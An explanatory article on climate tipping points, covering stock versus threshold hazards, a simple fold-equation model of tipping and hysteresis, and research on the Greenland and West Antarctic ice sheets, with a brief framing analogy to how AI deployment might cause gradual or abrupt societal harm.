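# Climate tipping elements: abrupt thresholds inside a hazard that builds up gradually, and what they suggest about AI deployment

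## Stock hazards, threshold hazards and how a gradual push can cause an abrupt change

Tipping elements are large parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, ocean currents and forests, that can shift into a different state once warming pushes them past a limit. Climate scientists have assessed them as a group since 2008. If part of the climate can change state, some years of emissions may matter far more than the years before them. This complicates the familiar picture of climate change, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the air, the planet warms in step, and no single emission is decisive. Artificial intelligence raises a comparable problem, because AI systems spread through a society by many separate deployments, and nobody yet knows whether harm from them would grow smoothly or start abruptly once the society reached some level of dependence on them.

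A stock hazard is a danger that grows with an accumulated total, to which each act adds a little. Carbon dioxide in the air is the usual example. A threshold hazard is a danger that is small or absent below some level and large above it. For example, a town behind a four-metre levee stays dry when the river is at 3.9 metres but floods when it reaches 4.1 metres.

The same situation can involve both a stock hazard and a threshold hazard. Rain gradually raises the river and the pressure on the levee, but the damage to the town comes all at once. Carbon dioxide may work in a similar way, warming the planet gradually as it accumulates and eventually pushing an ice sheet past a threshold.

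### Carbon dioxide as a stock

Carbon dioxide stays in the air after it is emitted, unlike noise, which ends when the machine stops. According to *Global carbon budget* (2026), CSIRO's summary of the yearly international count, land and ocean took up 49% of human emissions over the past decade. The rest stayed in the air, adding to what earlier years had left there. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, expects the concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

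The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found in its 2021 report on the physical science that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for each 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C ("likely" is the panel's word for a chance of at least two in three). People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at the best estimate gives roughly 1.08°C of warming from carbon dioxide over that period.

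The same multiplication gives the contribution of a single year. CSIRO projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 billion of the 2026 figure and changes in land use, such as deforestation, for the rest. So:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0195°C

One year of global emissions therefore adds about 0.02°C of warming, with an IPCC range of 0.012°C to 0.027°C. One tonne adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

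Measured warming offers a rough check. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its recent pace at 0.27°C per decade, or 0.027°C a year. This yearly rate should be higher than 0.0195°C because it also includes the effects of methane, other greenhouse gases and weaker cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight.

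The IPCC applies the proportional rule only while net emissions stay above zero. It found little evidence on whether the rule would hold if people removed more carbon dioxide from the air than they added. Harm also need not rise in proportion to warming. The panel expects that by 2100, coastal floods of a height that recently occurred once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of the world's tide gauges, and a small rise in average sea level is enough to cause an increase in frequency that large. A hazard is still a stock hazard if some additions do more harm than others, as long as every addition makes matters worse.

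Negotiators chose the temperature targets in the Paris Agreement, whereas a tipping point, where one exists, is a physical property of the ice or the ocean. In 2015 governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. By CSIRO's figures, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying under 1.5°C, which is about three and a half years of emissions at the 2026 rate. For 2°C the remainder is 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that the United Nations declared in September that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years. Warming stays proportional to total emissions at that point, so the tonne that exhausts the budget warms the planet exactly as much as the tonne before it.

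### What counts as a tipping point

Timothy Lenton and colleagues published the first major assessment of climate tipping elements in 2008 and named nine of them. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* restates their formal definition of a tipping point as a critical value of a control parameter, beyond which an infinitesimally small disturbance causes a significant change in the system. The control parameter is the variable that pushes the system, such as regional temperature or the flow of fresh water into an ocean. The definition requires a large response to a small extra push, but doesn't specify what drives the response, how long it takes or whether it can be reversed.

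Fourteen years later, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) revised the list in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* and added a mechanism to the definition. Under their definition, a tipping point occurs when change in a large part of the climate system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a warming threshold. *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points*, which takes its definition of a tipping element from them, sets the minimum size as subcontinental. A shallow lake that turns from clear to turbid, an example in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, behaves in the same way but is far too small to be a climate tipping element.

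Neither definition requires rapid change, although the popular use of the phrase suggests it. *The risk of climate ruin* points out that only some of the 2008 elements would be likely to change abruptly, over years or decades. David Armstrong McKay told Carbon Brief, in *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*, that a definition requiring rapid change would exclude the Greenland ice sheet, which might take a thousand years or more to melt but which nobody could stop from melting once it had passed its threshold. "Abrupt" is also a relative word in this literature. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* uses it for change that is faster than the forcing, the outside push on the system, and adds that a tipping element may lack one of the three usual marks, which are abruptness, large size and difficulty of reversal.

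The two definitions do differ on irreversibility. Armstrong McKay and his co-authors treat tipping as irreversible except in special cases. The 2008 definition includes changes that reverse readily, as long as a small push at the critical value has a large effect. Arctic summer sea ice could therefore appear on the 2008 list and not on the later one. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points* describes change after tipping as hard to reverse, meaning either that the old state does not return under the conditions in which it was lost, or that it returns far more slowly than it disappeared.

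### How a slow push produces a jump

A short equation, standard in the mathematics of dynamical systems, is enough to show how self-perpetuating change can follow from a gradual push:

dx/dt = x − x³ + L

The variable x is the state of the system, which could be the amount of ice a region has lost, in arbitrary units. L is the forcing, and dx/dt, on the left-hand side, is how fast x changes. None of the numbers below describes a real ice sheet or current.

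The term x on the right is the self-reinforcing feedback. The further the system is from zero, the faster this term drives it away. Melting ice is a physical example. Bright ice reflects sunlight, so where it disappears, the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat and more ice melts. The term −x³ is a brake. It is weak near zero but very strong further out, so it keeps x from growing without end.

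The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero, which for L = 0 happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are like valley floors, to which a ball returns after a small nudge. The state at 0 is like the ridge between them, where the slightest nudge sends the ball down one side or the other. In the equation, small nudges die away where 1 − 3x² is negative and grow where it is positive.

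Now let the system sit in the lower valley, the old state, and raise L slowly.

| Forcing L | Lower valley | Ridge | Upper valley | Rate at which a nudge from the lower valley dies away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.385 | none | none | 1.15 | n/a |

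The lower valley and the ridge approach each other and merge, which mathematicians call a fold. They meet where 1 − 3x² = 0, which on this side is x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. Substituting this into x − x³ + L = 0 gives L = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Just above this value of L, the only remaining resting state is near x = 2/√3, or about 1.15, and the system has to move there.

When L reaches 0.38, it has covered almost 99% of the distance to the limit, but the system has moved by only 0.37. The remaining one per cent moves it by nearly 1.8, almost five times as far. Someone who had measured only x and drawn a line through the measurements would have had little reason to expect that. However, the last column of the table shows that near the limit the system recovers from small nudges about ten times more slowly than it did at the start. Researchers look for this kind of slowing in climate records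 as a possible warning.

Feedback does not guarantee a jump. If the brake outweighs the feedback everywhere, as in dx/dt = −x − x³ + L, the system has a single resting state for each value of L. It then follows the forcing smoothly up and down, however large the forcing becomes. A feedback can amplify warming or melting considerably and still be too weak to create a second resting state. Much of the argument over whether a particular part of the climate has a tipping point is about whether its feedback is strong enough to overcome the brake.

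Suppose the system has tipped and someone brings L back to 0.38. The old valley exists again, but the system stays in the other one, at x = 1.15. It remains in that valley even at L = 0, where it rests at x = 1.00. The upper valley merges with the ridge, at x = 0.58, only when L falls to about −0.385, and the system then moves back towards the old side. This is called hysteresis, which means that the system returns to its old state at a lower forcing than the one at which it left. For any forcing between −0.385 and 0.385, the equation allows two stable states, and the system's history determines which one it occupies. An ice sheet with this property would not regrow just because the air had cooled to the temperature at which the collapse began.

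Commitment means that a change has become unavoidable although most of it has not yet happened. It appears when L stops just above the limit. If L is held at 0.395, the right-hand side is only about 0.01 around x = −0.58, so x changes very slowly there. A standard approximation gives π/√(√3 × 0.0101), or about 24 units of time, to pass through this narrow stretch, whereas at L = 0 a nudge from the lower valley largely faded within one or two units. For much of the passage x looks almost unchanged, even though the outcome is already settled if L stays at 0.395.

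Tipping can still be prevented while the system is creeping. If L falls to 0.30 while x is below the ridge at −0.34, the system slides back to the old valley, but once x has passed −0.34, the same reduction comes too late. How long a system can stay above its limit without tipping therefore depends on how fast it moves. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 assessment, concludes that slow climate systems can tolerate an overshoot for a time, while fast ones are vulnerable even to a short one.

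A system can be committed to further change without having a tipping point, simply because it responds slowly. The IPCC expects the sea to keep rising for centuries to millennia because the deep ocean is still warming and the ice sheets are still melting. It projects a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming is limited to 1.5°C, and 2 to 6 metres if it is limited to 2°C, though it has low confidence in these numbers. A long delay between cause and effect is therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

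### Tipping by level, by chance and by speed

In the fold equation, the system tips because the forcing reaches a certain level. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this B-tipping, after bifurcation, the mathematical term for a point at which resting states appear, vanish or lose their stability. They also describe two other kinds. In N-tipping, random noise pushes the system out of a valley that still exists. A kick must move x by 1 to carry it over the ridge when L is 0, but only by 0.11 when L is 0.38, so a noisy system can tip well before the forcing reaches the limit. In R-tipping, or rate-induced tipping, the forcing changes too fast for the system to keep up with its moving valley. Their simplest example is dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a fixed positive number and the forcing λ rises at a steady speed r. At any fixed λ there is a valley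 and a ridge, always the same distance apart, so no level of λ causes tipping by itself. Measured relative to the moving forcing, with y = x + λ, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − μ + r, and its resting states vanish as soon as r exceeds μ. A system that starts at rest can therefore follow λ any distance if r is below μ, but it always tips if r is above μ and the rise lasts long enough.

Ashwin and colleagues stress that the three causes can act together, but they have different implications for judging risk by total emissions. Under the IPCC's proportional rule, 1,000 billion tonnes warm the planet by about the same amount whether people emit them over thirty years or sixty. For a part of the climate prone to rate-induced tipping, faster emissions could be more dangerous even though the final temperature is the same.

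### Four questions for each case

Real systems rarely match these definitions exactly. Four questions show where a given system differs from a pure stock or a pure threshold, and they apply to both ice sheets and the spread of AI systems.

1. Does each unit add harm? For the warming effect of carbon dioxide the answer is yes, down to the single tonne. For the river behind the levee it is no until the water reaches the top. There is also a position in between, in which a unit adds no damage of its own but raises the chance of passing a limit whose location nobody knows. Global Tipping Points describes the climate this way, with the crossing of several tipping points becoming more likely for each 0.1°C of warming. At the IPCC's central value, 0.1°C corresponds to about 222 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

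2. Is there an identifiable deciding act? In the fold equation some particular increase takes L past 0.385, so in principle one contribution is decisive. In practice x may barely move for a long time afterwards, and when noise is present the same contribution might or might not have tipped the system. A town can establish the hour at which the river topped the levee, but it cannot name the raindrop. It matters a good deal whether the deciding act, if there is one, is something that a person or a government could have recognised at the time and refused to do.

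3. Can anyone see the limit in advance? An engineer can measure a levee. For parts of the climate the evidence comes from models, from traces of past climates and from signs such as slower recovery, and Ashwin and colleagues cite work that doubts whether forecasts from such signs are always reliable. A jump caused by noise alone need not involve any approach to a limit in the forcing, and so may give no such sign. The IPCC has high confidence only in a modest statement, that abrupt responses and tipping points cannot be ruled out.

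4. Can anyone undo the change? The answer has several parts: whether people can reduce the forcing at all, how far below the original limit they would have to bring it, and how long the system would then take to recover. With little hysteresis and a quick response, passing the limit is a costly mistake that people can correct. With a wide gap between the two limits, or a recovery that takes thousands of years, it is permanent for everyone now alive.

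## The Greenland ice sheet: a limit that can be passed for a time

Greenland's ice would raise the world's seas by 7.42 metres if all of it melted. In most models the ice sheet has a tipping point, and current warming is either close to it or already past it. But the ice responds so slowly that people could pass the tipping point and still save most of the ice sheet by cooling the planet within a few centuries.

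### How melting feeds on itself

An ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it when meltwater runs off or icebergs break away. Glaciologists call the difference between snowfall and surface losses the surface mass balance. Petrini, Scherrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt*, describe what happens when this balance falls. Warm summers remove more ice near the edges than snow replaces, so the surface sinks. Lower air is warmer, by about 6°C per kilometre in their model. A surface that sinks 100 metres is therefore in air about 0.6°C warmer, even if the climate has stopped warming. The warmer air melts more ice and the surface sinks further, a process called the melt-elevation feedback. The surface also darkens as it melts, which adds to the feedback.

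Several processes counteract the loss of ice. The weight of the ice presses the bedrock down, so as the ice thins, the rock rises over centuries to thousands of years and lifts the surface back into colder air. Warmer air carries more moisture, and cloud and snowfall can increase over the interior as the edge of the ice retreats inland. Fewer glaciers then reach the sea, so the ice sheet loses less ice as icebergs.

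### Estimates of the limit

Alexander Robinson and colleagues made an influential early estimate in 2012. They used an ice-sheet model with a simplified regional climate and checked it against Greenland's ice in the last interglacial, a warm period about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) reports that at 1.6°C above pre-industrial temperatures, their model had only one stable state left, with about 15% of today's ice. Reaching that state would raise sea level by about 6 metres.

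Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, compared two ice-sheet models. In each, they warmed Greenland's summers over one century, then held the temperature constant for another 100,000 years. One model, Yelmo-REMBO, lost nearly all its ice above about 1.7°C of global warming. The other, PISM-dEBM, did so above about 2.3°C. PISM-dEBM also had intermediate stable states, in which 50% to 90% of the ice remained after the southwest had melted.

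Petrini and colleagues found a higher limit, 3.4°C. They took surface conditions from ten stretches of a climate simulation, most of them 23 years long, and repeated each stretch for up to 80,000 years. These are eight of the ten runs:

| Global warming (°C) | Ice left at the end (metres of sea level) | Years until the ice reached its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.79 | 11,000 |
| 2.8 | 6.19 | 14,000 |
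| 3.0 | 4.54 | 35,000 |
| 3.2 | 3.95 | 31,000 |
| 3.4 | 1.72 | 40,000 |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 25,000 |
| 4.0 | 0.42 | 12,000 |
| 5.2 | 0.08 | 5,000 |

The ice declines in two steps, one between 2.8°C and 3.0°C and a larger one between 3.2°C and 3.4°C. The second step depends on a small area in the central west, where the ice edge rests against high ground near the coast. Once the ice loses contact with that ground, it retreats across the island. When Petrini and colleagues switched off the melt-elevation feedback in this area alone, the run at 3.4°C kept about half its ice.

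Bedrock rebound explains part of the disagreement between estimates. Without it, the limit in Petrini and colleagues' model fell from 3.4°C to 1.6°C. Their method also raises the figure, because they took the surface conditions from a climate that was still warming. They point out that snow exposed to a lasting 3.4°C would deteriorate further and absorb less meltwater. Their ice sheet also started about an eighth larger than the real one. The 3.4°C figure is therefore better read as a high estimate than as a correction of the lower ones.

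The conversion from Greenland's temperature to the world's is another source of difference. Bochow and colleagues assumed that summers around Greenland warm by 1.19°C for each degree of global warming. In the PISM-dEBM model, the ice sheet is lost at 2.2°C of local summer warming above recent levels. Dividing that by 1.19 and adding the 0.5°C of global warming that had already happened gives a global limit of roughly 2.3°C. If Greenland's summers warmed by 2°C for each global degree, the same ice sheet would reach its limit at 1.6°C of global warming.

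Jonathan Gregory and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. In their model, the final amount of ice declined almost in a straight line with warming, without a sharp limit. The model included the response of clouds and snowfall, which Petrini and colleagues left out, but not the rebound of the bedrock. Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz (2025), in *Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, included both the atmospheric response and the rebound, along with the ocean and vegetation. At pre-industrial carbon dioxide levels, they still found at least four stable ice sheets, one close to today's and three with about 48%, 28% and 19% of the pre-industrial volume. This supports the idea that Greenland's ice depends on its history as well as on the current climate, although these runs do not show how much warming would make the large ice sheet disappear.

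Broader reviews put the limit lower than Petrini and colleagues do. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) cites a range of 0.8°C to 3.0°C from the 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. Global Tipping Points places the limit at around 1.5°C, with high confidence that one exists. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) gives 1.52°C, using a single cubic equation for the ice sheet that is much like the fold equation. This figure is not independent evidence because the equation's values come from a larger ice-sheet model.

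### A limit measured in carbon

In 2023, Dennis Höning and co-authors expressed the limit as a total amount of carbon, which ties it directly to the stock. Höning, Willeit and Ganopolski restate in *Reversibility of Greenland ice sheet mass loss under artificial carbon dioxide removal* (2024) that above about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the southern part of the ice sheet melts in the long run and the sea rises by 1.8 metres. Above about 2,500 billion tonnes, the whole ice sheet melts. They treat the first figure as uncertain and warn that the risk of irreversible loss grows as emissions approach 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes.

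A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the two limits equal about 3,670 and 9,170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the IPCC's proportional rule, these totals would warm the planet by about 1.7°C and 4.1°C. The second figure is well above the temperatures at which Greenland lost its ice in Bochow and colleagues' models, because those models held the warming constant for 100,000 years. In Höning and colleagues' simulations, carbon dioxide begins to decline soon after emissions stop, so the peak is brief compared with the time the ice sheet takes to respond.

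The timing of emissions within a century or so hardly affects the result after a thousand years. A tonne emitted in 1950 and a tonne emitted in 2026 count almost equally towards the limit, so in this model Greenland's threshold is an amount of cumulative emissions.

Höning and colleagues estimated that people had emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon and would reach the first limit in about 50 years at the current rate. The limit is probably closer than that. The IPCC's total of 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2019 already equals about 650 billion tonnes of carbon. If emissions have averaged 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year since then, the total will be about 730 billion tonnes of carbon at the end of 2026. At the 2026 rate, the world would then reach 1,000 billion tonnes in about 23 years and 1,500 billion in about 65.

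### Passing the limit and coming back

An ice sheet's temperature limit describes where the ice will end up if the warmth lasts. Whether a temporary overshoot is safe depends on how high it goes and how long it lasts. In the fold equation, the system takes about 24 units of time to get through the narrow stretch when the forcing is 0.01 above the limit, and about 12 when the excess is four times as large. An overshoot that lasts twice as long must therefore stay about a quarter as far above the limit to be safe.

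*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that this inverse-square rule overestimates the safe excess when an overshoot is short compared with the system's response time. A strong, short push moves the system by roughly the excess multiplied by the duration, and the system is safe only if it moves less than the distance to the ridge. Halving the duration therefore doubles the safe excess instead of quadrupling it. Even a century is short for an ice sheet, so the inverse-square rule could overstate how far people can safely exceed Greenland's limit.

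Bochow and colleagues simulated overshoots directly. In their first set of runs, warming peaked in 2100 at up to 6.4°C above pre-industrial levels, then fell to its final level by 2200. The outcome depended only on the final temperature. If warming came back to 1.5°C or less, the ice sheet survived, with a lasting loss equivalent to less than 1 metre of sea level. If warming settled above the model's limit, the ice eventually disappeared, even when the temperature had never been higher than its final level. In both models, the ice sheet would survive 6.4°C of warming that fell to 1.5°C within a century, but would eventually disappear if warming reached 2.5°C and stayed there.

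The limit can be passed for a time because the ice responds slowly. The melt-elevation feedback depends on the height of the surface, and a century of heat does not lower the surface far enough for the feedback to take over. In a press text carried by SpaceNews, Höning says that a brief period at 2°C would not set off the feedback, which needs temperatures to stay high for hundreds of years or longer.

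The runs show what the ice could tolerate, but cooling the planet that fast is far beyond anything people can do at present. By the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions, going from 6.4°C to 1.5°C means removing about 10,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over one century that is 109 billion tonnes a year, two and a half times what the world now emits. The ratio may not hold when carbon dioxide is being removed.

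In a second set of runs, Bochow and colleagues varied the length of the cooling from 100 to 10,000 years. When temperatures returned to 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels in less than 500 years, ice loss raised sea level by at most about half a metre. When the return took 1,000 years, the rise stayed below 1.25 metres. When it took more than 5,000 years, the whole ice sheet could disappear before growing back, raising sea level by about 7 metres in the meantime. Coasts could therefore be flooded for thousands of years even if the ice sheet eventually recovered.

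### When has the ice sheet crossed its limit?

Global temperature can pass the limit within a few years. The ice sheet reaches a second limit only later, when it has lost so much ice that cooling would no longer restore it. In the fold equation, this happens when x passes the ridge, long after L has passed 0.385.

Höning and colleagues looked for that amount by adding between 0 and 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon to the air in their model, waiting 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 years, and then returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level over another thousand years. The ice sheet's recovery depended on how much ice it had already lost, whatever combination of emissions and waiting time had caused the loss. The ice grew back if the loss had raised sea level by no more than about 0.4 metres. After larger losses it did not fully recover, and if the loss exceeded about 0.9 metres, the ice regrew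 only until the loss was back down to 0.9 metres.

For comparison, Petrini and colleagues cite projections of 0.01 to 0.18 metres of sea-level rise from Greenland by 2100, depending on emissions. Temperature may therefore pass its limit this century while ice loss stays well below its own limit. Even in the fastest case in the table, at 5.2°C, complete loss took 5,000 years, raising sea level by an average of about 15 centimetres a century.

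Scientists also disagree about how much ice can melt before the damage becomes permanent. Andernach and colleagues find that once the ice sheet shrinks below a threshold of 83% to 70% of its pre-industrial volume, at least half of it will disappear for good, even if the world returns to pre-industrial temperatures. Melting to that threshold would raise sea level by about 1.3 to 2.2 metres. But in both of Bochow and colleagues' models, the ice eventually grew back from nothing at 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The results may differ because the models include different processes. Andernach and colleagues simulate changes in winds and snowfall that hinder the regrowth of a small ice sheet, such as a warm, dry wind that blows down from the ice onto nearby land. They also cite work by Gregory and colleagues in which the ice regrew partly or fully depending only on the assumed brightness of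 snow. Until scientists resolve this disagreement, counting on regrowth would be unwise.

### The four questions for Greenland

Greenland is a stock hazard in which the harm rises steeply at one or more points, but each additional tonne of carbon dioxide does some harm both below and above the limit. Every temperature increase that Bochow and colleagues tested melted some ice, although the loss was moderate at low warming. Beyond the limit, more warming speeds up the collapse, which took 40,000 years at 3.4°C and 5,000 years at 5.2°C in Petrini and colleagues' runs.

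All the carbon dioxide that the world emits in 2026 amounts to about 1.2% of Höning and colleagues' first limit, so no single emission decides the ice sheet's fate. Later generations can still reverse the warming after temperature passes the limit, and the outcome depends on whether people cool the planet over the following centuries. Governments may never be able to recognise the last chance to do so.

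The limit is also hard to locate in advance. Warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which is within the limit's estimated range of 0.8°C to 3.0°C, so the world may already have passed it. Petra Langebroek, a climate researcher in Bergen, says in Inside Climate News' *Greenland’s Nearing a Climate Tipping Point* that scientists do not know whether the threshold is far away, close by or behind us. Ice cores from the central west contain signs that an abrupt change may be approaching, but they come from one part of the ice sheet. The last interglacial constrains the limit only loosely. Global warming then probably stayed below 2°C and Greenland contributed no more than 4 metres to sea level, so either the temperature stayed below the limit or it passed the limit too briefly for the ice to collapse.

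After the limit is passed, people still have some time to get back below it. Höning and colleagues conclude that carbon removal would have to begin within the next centuries and on a massive scale. By the IPCC's ratio, even half a degree of cooling requires removing about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 26 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. If people wait until the south of the ice sheet has melted, the same removal may no longer bring the ice back.

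## The West Antarctic ice sheet: retreat that may continue after warming stops

If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, it would raise sea level by about three metres. That is less than half the rise Greenland's ice would cause, but West Antarctica could lose its ice faster. Most of the ice sheet rests on bedrock below sea level, so warm ocean water can melt its edges from underneath. In recent simulations, Thwaites Glacier collapses over some centuries if today's ocean temperatures last, and the neighbouring Pine Island Glacier usually collapses too. Scientists disagree about how much cooling would still prevent this.

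### How retreat feeds on itself

Ice flows outward from the middle of the ice sheet until it reaches water deep enough to lift it, at a boundary called the grounding line. The floating ice beyond this line, still attached to the glacier, is called an ice shelf. The sea rises when ice crosses the grounding line, but melting a shelf hardly changes sea level because the shelf already displaces its own weight of water.

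Ice is about nine-tenths as dense as seawater, so it floats once its thickness falls below roughly 1.11 times the depth of the water. Where the bed is 1,000 metres below sea level, the ice at the grounding line is about 1,110 metres thick. The bed under central West Antarctica is deeper than at the grounding line, so a retreating grounding line moves into thicker ice.

Johannes Weertman argued in 1974 that thicker ice at the grounding line would flow out faster and so cause more retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. They disputed it for decades, partly because computer models gave inconsistent results. Schoof (2007), in *Ice sheet grounding line dynamics*, supplied a formula for the outflow:

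q ∝ h^4.75

Here q is the amount of ice that crosses each metre of grounding line in a year, and h is the thickness of the ice at that line. The exponent equals (m + n + 3)/(m + 1), where n describes how ice deforms under stress and m describes how it slides over its bed. Schoof used n = 3 and m = 1/3, which gives 19/4, or 4.75. If the ice is 10% thicker, q is therefore about 57% larger (1.1^4.75 ≈ 1.57). A different assumption about sliding would change the exponent.

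A grounding line is stable only if a small retreat reduces outflow by more than it reduces the snow the ice sheet collects. Suppose snowfall and outflow are in balance and the grounding line is 1,000 kilometres from the centre of the ice sheet. If the line retreats 10 kilometres, the ice sheet collects 1% less snow. If the bed at the new position is 1% deeper, outflow rises by 4.8%, so the ice sheet loses about 6% more ice than it gains and the line keeps retreating. If the bed is 1% shallower, outflow falls by 4.7% and the line moves back towards the sea.

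Schoof also simulated an ice sheet on a bed with a deep basin behind a shallow sill. He cooled the ice in steps, which made it stiffer and slower to flow. At −17°C, −22°C and −27°C, the grounding line settled on the inland side of the basin. At −32°C it advanced over the sill to the edge of the continental shelf. When he warmed the ice again, the grounding line stayed near the shelf edge at −27°C and −22°C and retreated across the basin only at −17°C. At −22°C the ice sheet could therefore be large or small, depending on its history, just as the fold equation allows two resting states for the same forcing. On a bed that sloped steadily down towards the sea, there was no hysteresis because the grounding line had only one stable position for each set of conditions.

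### How floating shelves hold the ice back

Schoof's formula describes a shelf that floats freely, but many Antarctic shelves lie in bays or catch on high points of the seabed. The resulting drag holds back the glacier behind them, an effect called buttressing. Buttressing reduces the stress that stretches the ice at the grounding line. In an extended version of the formula, outflow varies with that stress to the power 2.25, so halving the stress cuts outflow to 21% of its former value.

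Combining the two exponents shows how much buttressing a glacier needs in order to hold its outflow steady as the ice at its grounding line thickens:

| Thickness at the grounding line | Outflow with no change in buttressing | Cut in stress needed to keep outflow unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% greater | 1.6 times | 18% |
| 25% greater | 2.9 times | 38% |
| 50% greater | 6.9 times | 58% |
| Doubled | 27 times | 77% |

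A strong enough shelf can therefore hold a grounding line in place on a bed that deepens inland, where the simple theory allows no stable position. Theoretical work since 2012 has confirmed this, so the shape of the bed alone does not show that a glacier is past its tipping point. Schoof warns against treating buttressing as a fixed number, because it depends on the shape of the shelf, which changes during a retreat.

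The ocean affects the glaciers mainly by thinning their floating ice shelves. Deep water some 3°C to 4°C above the melting point flows under the shelves of Thwaites and Pine Island and melts them from below. Pine Island's grounding line retreated 31 kilometres in 20 years, and parts of Thwaites' have been retreating by up to 1.2 kilometres a year. Some recent studies suggest that Thwaites' shelves already do little or nothing to hold back the glacier.

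### Is the retreat already irreversible?

Satellites can measure the retreat, but not what sustains it. Warm water may still be pushing the glaciers back, in which case they would stop retreating if the water cooled, or the retreat may have become self-sustaining. As in Greenland, the climate can become warm enough to eventually make ice loss self-sustaining long before the ice reaches that point. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating these two thresholds as one.

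Hill, Urruty and colleagues (2023), in *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines*, tested whether the retreat is already self-sustaining. In three ice-sheet models, they warmed the water under the shelves by 1°C, 3°C or 5°C for 20 years, then removed the extra heat. At 5°C, Pine Island's shelf disappeared in all three models, and in two of them the grounding line retreated 3 to 7 kilometres, partly across a bed that deepens inland. The grounding line then advanced again and the shelf grew back. At Thwaites, the extra outflow faded with a typical time of 8 to 15 years. None of the runs showed a self-sustaining retreat from today's position.

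A weakness of the test is that it requires a glacier that starts in balance, and the real ones are losing ice. In two of the models, Hill and colleagues therefore adjusted the gains and losses of ice until the glaciers were steady. The adjustment was largest in the region in question, and they had to assume that it did not move the tipping point. The third model needed no such adjustment and produced the same result, which makes the finding more convincing.

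Most model results suggest that today's climate would cause a collapse if it lasted. Ian Joughin and colleagues found in 2014 that under present-day melting, Thwaites would retreat moderately this century and probably begin a rapid collapse within 200 to 900 years. In *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines* (2023), the second part of the work by Hill's group, Reese, Garbe and colleagues ran 15 versions of one model from 1850 to 2015 and then for 10,000 years under the present climate. Thwaites collapsed in all 15, and Pine Island retreated at least partly in 12. Antarctica's simulated ice loss raised sea level by 2.7 to 3.5 metres.

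In a newer study, *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (2025), van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues started from the glaciers' actual imbalance. They tuned their model to reproduce the thinning that satellites observe, then held ocean conditions constant. In the simulations, Antarctica lost ice at about today's rate for four centuries, adding 0.5 millimetres a year to sea level. After about 500 years, Thwaites' grounding line passed a ridge 45 kilometres inland of its present position, and the loss accelerated, adding about 3 millimetres a year. By year 750 the Thwaites and Pine Island basins had lost almost all their ice, raising sea level by 1.2 metres. Both glaciers collapsed in every version of the model, and a second model with different physics gave a similar result.

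The speed of collapse is much less certain than the collapse itself. Reese and colleagues found a maximum rate of 0.9 millimetres a year, less than a third of the later figure, and only 8 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300. Their runs probably understate the loss. In eight of the 15, Antarctica lost no ice or gained some between 1992 and 2015, while observations show a loss equal to 7.6 millimetres of sea level over almost the same period. Van den Akker and colleagues avoided this error by starting from the observed thinning, but this also builds into their model whatever caused the thinning, including any temporary part of that cause.

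The two groups also left out the rebound of the bedrock, which made a large difference to estimates for Greenland. Rising bedrock would make the water at the grounding line shallower and so reduce outflow. Both groups kept the outer edge of the ice shelves at or near its present position. Real shelves may break back further and provide less buttressing, which would increase outflow.

### How much cooling would stop it

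Reese and colleagues looked for the point of no return by switching their model back to pre-industrial conditions at different times. When they switched after 300 years of the present climate, the grounding lines stopped or advanced again in every version of the model. After 500 years, the retreat continued in three versions despite the cooling, and after 1,000 years in four. When they waited the full 10,000 years, Thwaites did not recover in any version, even after another 20,000 years of pre-industrial climate. They conclude that the region "has not tipped yet".

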